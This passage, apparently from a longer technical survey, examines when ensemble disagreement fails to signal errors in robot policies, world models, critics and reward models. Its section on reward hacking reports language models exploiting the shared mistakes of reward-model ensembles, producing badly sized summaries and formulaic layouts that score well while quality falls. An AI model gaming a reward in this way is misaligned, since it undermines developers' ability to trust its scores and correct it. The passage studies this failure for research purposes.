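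A performance loss under shift is also a difference between performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If a labelling mistake moved every grasp by 2 cm, success would already be low in familiar tests, and the engineers would probably notice. A loss without warning is more likely to come from an error that all members share only in the unfamiliar region, as when five networks all reach for 31 cm and the mug is at 40 cm. In Zerhoudi's data, the corresponding error, which all models shared but which varied between countries, made up 21% of the error variance. Engineers can recognise this kind of error by measuring outcomes at a few unfamiliar positions. The members' errors will be in the same direction, and their mean prediction will be wrong by many times the spread.

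### When training removes the disagreement

Young (2026) argues more radically, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, that ensemble disagreement reflects how the networks were optimised, not what the data leave unknown. The argument starts from a constructed case, restated here with mugs. In each of many workshops, a coin toss decides whether the mugs on the right half of the table are glued down. All the demonstrations come from the left half, where the outcomes don't depend on the glue. However many there are, the chance that a right-half mug is glued stays at 50%. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore log 2, or 0.69 nats, and trying a single mug on the right would remove it.

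Suppose engineers train several networks on many such workshops to predict the right half from left-half data. The best possible prediction is 50%. Better training brings every network closer to 50%, so their disagreement shrinks toward zero even though the uncertainty about the glue is unchanged.

Young's proof needs three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best prediction, and no other prediction does equally well.
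- With enough training, networks from different random seeds all approach it.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when the members are identical.

Young tested a noisier version in which the hidden fact determines the outcome only 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the mutual information of an eight-member ensemble fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training.

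Young concedes that disagreement would be correct if the ensemble were a true sample from the posterior, meaning that each possible model appeared as often as the data make it probable. Half the members would then predict 10% and the other half 90%, giving a mutual information of 0.368. The objection therefore applies to ordinary training, and other ways of building an ensemble might still work.

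It also matters that the theorem concerns networks that learn from many datasets. A robot ensemble trained on one set of demonstrations is closer to the other case Young analyses, where many different solutions fit the data perfectly. For a linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent adjusts only the part of the weights that the data determine, and the rest keep their random starting values. The ensemble variance at an input x is then

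α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that no combination of training inputs covers. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble matches it only when α happens to equal τ, and doubling α quadruples the estimate without any change in the data.

The factor α² multiplies the variance at every input, so it cancels out of ρ, and in this model disagreement ranks inputs in exactly the right order. This result therefore weakens the claim about small rises less than it might seem to, and is mainly a reason not to interpret the absolute size of the variance.

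The collapse in the workshop case would be worse, because it would remove the signal. One sign would be disagreement that keeps shrinking at an untried position as training continues. A possible remedy is the random prior described earlier, which keeps members apart where there are no data. Young cites earlier work in which ensembles become posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights. The other remedy is to collect data where it will reduce the uncertainty. In the noisy workshop case, ten attempts on the right half bring the uncertainty below 0.01 nats on average, while more demonstrations on the left half never reduce it. Young's experiments use small artificial problems, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often robot ensembles collapse in this way.

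### Far from the training data

An uncertainty estimate that correlates well with error near the training data can correlate poorly further away. Besides the five TD-MPC2 models discussed earlier, Vakalis trained five PreJEPA world models, which predict features of future camera images. All five modelled the same simulated cheetah. When the actions came from a policy for the task, disagreement between the models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their prediction error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.080, so disagreement was essentially useless for identifying the worst predictions. When Vakalis varied the starting situation and the actions separately, the correlation declined as either became less like the training data.

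The correlation may have been lost because the models' predicted futures varied less than the real ones and drifted towards the training data. If all five models predict that an unusual movement soon turns back into ordinary running, their predictions will agree but be wrong. Vakalis observed the drift but doesn't claim that it caused the loss of correlation. Vakalis also cites a 2026 result by Berger and colleagues showing that disagreement in a different kind of world model could fall while the physical error grew.

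The correlation of 0.027 covers only random actions. Disagreement could still have been higher for random actions as a group than for ordinary ones. If so, an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off for random actions but could not have distinguished slight errors from severe ones. A robot arm that picks up mugs would then stop at every unfamiliar position, including those where the grasp would have worked.

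One remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis averaged this distance with the percentile of the disagreement, which raised the overall rank correlation by 0.024 for the PreJEPA models. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to two other designs.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Combined score | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
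| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combined score did slightly worse than disagreement in both cases, so the remedy did not transfer, at least in this form and on this one task. The problem was not universal, though, because disagreement ranked the errors of the TD-MPC2 models well across a mix of near and distant cases. A team can check its own estimator by computing the correlation between disagreement and error separately for ordinary and unusual actions.

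### Critics trained on narrow data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recordings, with no further practice. The critics, which predict return, may then overrate actions that the recordings never include, and engineers often use disagreement between critics to detect this. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a fallback around it. They trained one policy to imitate the recordings and another by reinforcement learning with ten critics. At each step, the robot takes the reinforcement learning policy's action only if

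median value of that action − f · σ ≥ median value of the imitated action

Here σ is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions for the reinforcement learning action. The weight f is larger when the recorded returns vary little, which makes the robot more cautious.

The table gives average returns on simulated walking and hopping robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

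| Recordings | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Two-legged walker, expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| One-legged hopper, expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| One-legged hopper, varied quality | 26.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

With expert recordings of the hopper, always imitating would have scored almost three times as much as switching, so the switching rule evidently didn't choose imitation often enough. Neggatu and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the recordings, which left the critics overconfident about actions outside them. They report observing this during training, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of disagreement against error.

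If the explanation is right, a heavier penalty would help little, because f · σ stays small when σ is close to zero. Neggatu and colleagues instead suggest EDAC, a training method that pushes critics to differ, but they note that it needs extra computation and lowers performance on other datasets. Judging by the last row, more varied recordings also seem to help, although those recordings differ in quality too. Narrow data don't always cause the problem, since switching worked well with expert recordings of the other two robots. A result far below that of the fallback policy is a reason to suspect the problem.

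### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can also fail while doing what it learned to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agents had learned to move right, which had always earned the reward and was apparently easier to learn than looking for the coin.

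This need not raise an uncertainty estimate, because the agent knows how to jump over the pits and training reinforced the choice to keep moving right thousands of times. An ensemble may not help, because the agents behaved the same way across several random seeds, so its members would agree on running past the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could escape this failure by asking for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with a misplaced coin. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy, and set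 the thresholds using values from familiar levels.

The agent seldom asked for help near the coin. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, after running past the coin. Help still improved the results at every request rate, presumably because the expert could steer the agent back. Uncertainty therefore rose too late to warn of the mistake, though asking for help could still limit the damage.

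A control condition weakens even this result, because an agent that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than one that used any of the action-based measures. Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is. When applied to the agent's internal features, it only matched random asking. The experiment therefore shows that help is useful, but not that uncertainty is a good way to decide when to ask for it.

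To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask, using the levels with misplaced coins. The one given the game screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, no estimator that relies on them could react to a misplaced coin.

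A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern more widely. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Handing over control at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three. The study also trained handover policies directly on the test conditions, which no real team could do. These policies did much better in 10 of the 19 environments, so there was plenty of room for a better signal. In 15 environments, they did better when they received the raw observation and not just the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

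The best-supported remedy is to change the training. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. This requires engineers to know which feature the agent might mistake for its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports progress without that knowledge, using a second program that keeps changing the training levels to find those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an agent's training history to try to predict which goal it will pursue. The study covers more than 100 training histories, with each agent tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and reports that the predictions fit the results well. Both approaches aim to prevent or foresee the failure before the agent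 is in use, when an uncertainty estimate would have nothing to react to.

### Search that finds the shared errors

Shared errors do more harm when training can exploit them. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. The language model can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Using an ensemble of reward models may help, because an answer that exploits one member's mistakes may not exploit the others'.

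Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the defence on summaries and on a chat assistant. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. On familiar answers the 25 were almost equally accurate. For the smallest models on one summarising task, accuracy was 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on language models with different seeds picked different answers more than half the time.

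Disagreement also grew as the language model trained against one of the reward models, so the estimate did respond to the shift. Ensembles used this disagreement, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, and were more robust than single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different seeds from the start of training did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage.

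Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistant overused formulaic layouts. All the ensemble members rewarded these features, so the answers earned high scores with little disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Coste and others, who concluded in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. The 2023 study used artificially generated preference labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

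Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgments of several evaluator models. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab put a limit on how much such a search can gain. If a program picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the ensemble overstates the winner's quality on average by at most

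√(2v ln K)

plus any constant offset, where v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. For 16 candidates, this gives 1.05 for the ensemble with uncorrelated errors in the earlier table (v = 0.20) and 2.26 for the one with a correlation of 0.9 (v = 0.92). The second ensemble can overstate quality by more than twice as much while showing a tenth of the disagreement. With 256 candidates, both limits grow by a further 41%.

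The same thing could happen to a robot policy that trains inside a world model with a penalty on disagreement. Training favours actions with a high predicted return and low disagreement, which can be good actions or ones that every ensemble member overrates for the same reason. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence of safety after training than before. Engineers would be safer monitoring the policy with an estimator that played no part in training it, preferably one built on different data or a different design. Starting the ensemble members from different points has reduced reward hacking without ending it, and Eisenstein and colleagues find a separate benefit from keeping the language model close to its original behaviour. The warning sign is a score that keeps improving while an outside measure of quality stalls or falls.

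### Rises that no failure follows

False alarms have at least three causes, and the simplest is harmless novelty. The recoloured mug is unfamiliar but no harder to grasp, and mild image noise raised some scores in the robot experiments without lowering success. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but there is indirect evidence that measures focused on unfamiliarity tend to predict trouble less well than others. Danesh and colleagues found that simple confidence scores did significantly better than an anomaly detector in 10 of their 19 environments. In the table of world models above, distance from the training data also ranked errors less well than disagreement did.

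The usual remedies are to compute the score late in the policy's processing, where irrelevant differences may have faded, or to require a second signal before raising an alarm. Both have helped in individual experiments, though many successful episodes still set off the two-signal alarm described earlier. Engineers can also add examples of changes known to be harmless, such as other mug colours, to the familiar sample that sets the threshold. This raises the threshold for every input, so the alarm may miss some mugs that are out of place.

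The estimate can also mislead when members' errors cancel. Suppose five networks place the mug at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm, and its true position is 10 cm. The standard deviation is 1.4 cm, but the mean is exactly right. That disagreement is a false alarm if the arm follows the mean, but an accurate guide to the typical error if it follows one member chosen at random. Evaluators should therefore compare disagreement with the error of whichever prediction the robot acts on.

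Aleatoric noise can also pass for epistemic uncertainty. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so two identical policies will produce different actions. If engineers run each member n times, average its actions and then compute the variance between members, they get approximately

V_between + V_within / n

where V_between is the variance between the members' true averages and V_within is the variance of a single member's actions. Let V_between be 0.02 cm² and V_within 0.25 cm². With one run per member the estimate is 0.27 cm², of which 93% is noise. At a mug position where the demonstrators used several good grasps, V_within might be 1 cm², and the estimate would jump to 1.02 cm² although the data cover that position just as well.

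More runs fix this, but they slow decisions. With 25 runs per member, the two estimates fall to 0.03 and 0.06 cm². Comparing the members' action distributions directly, as velocity-field disagreement does, avoids much of the problem. More runs don't reduce bias, however. In a secondary analysis by Zerhoudi, sampling noise made up at most 9% of any simulator's squared error, so unlimited runs would have left at least 91% of it.

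When engineers can't tell whether a high estimate reflects noise or missing data, they can record more demonstrations at the position that triggered the alarm and retrain. If the estimate hardly falls, it is probably picking up noise. The demonstrations have to come from that position because Young's workshop example shows that epistemic uncertainty can also persist no matter how much data is collected elsewhere.
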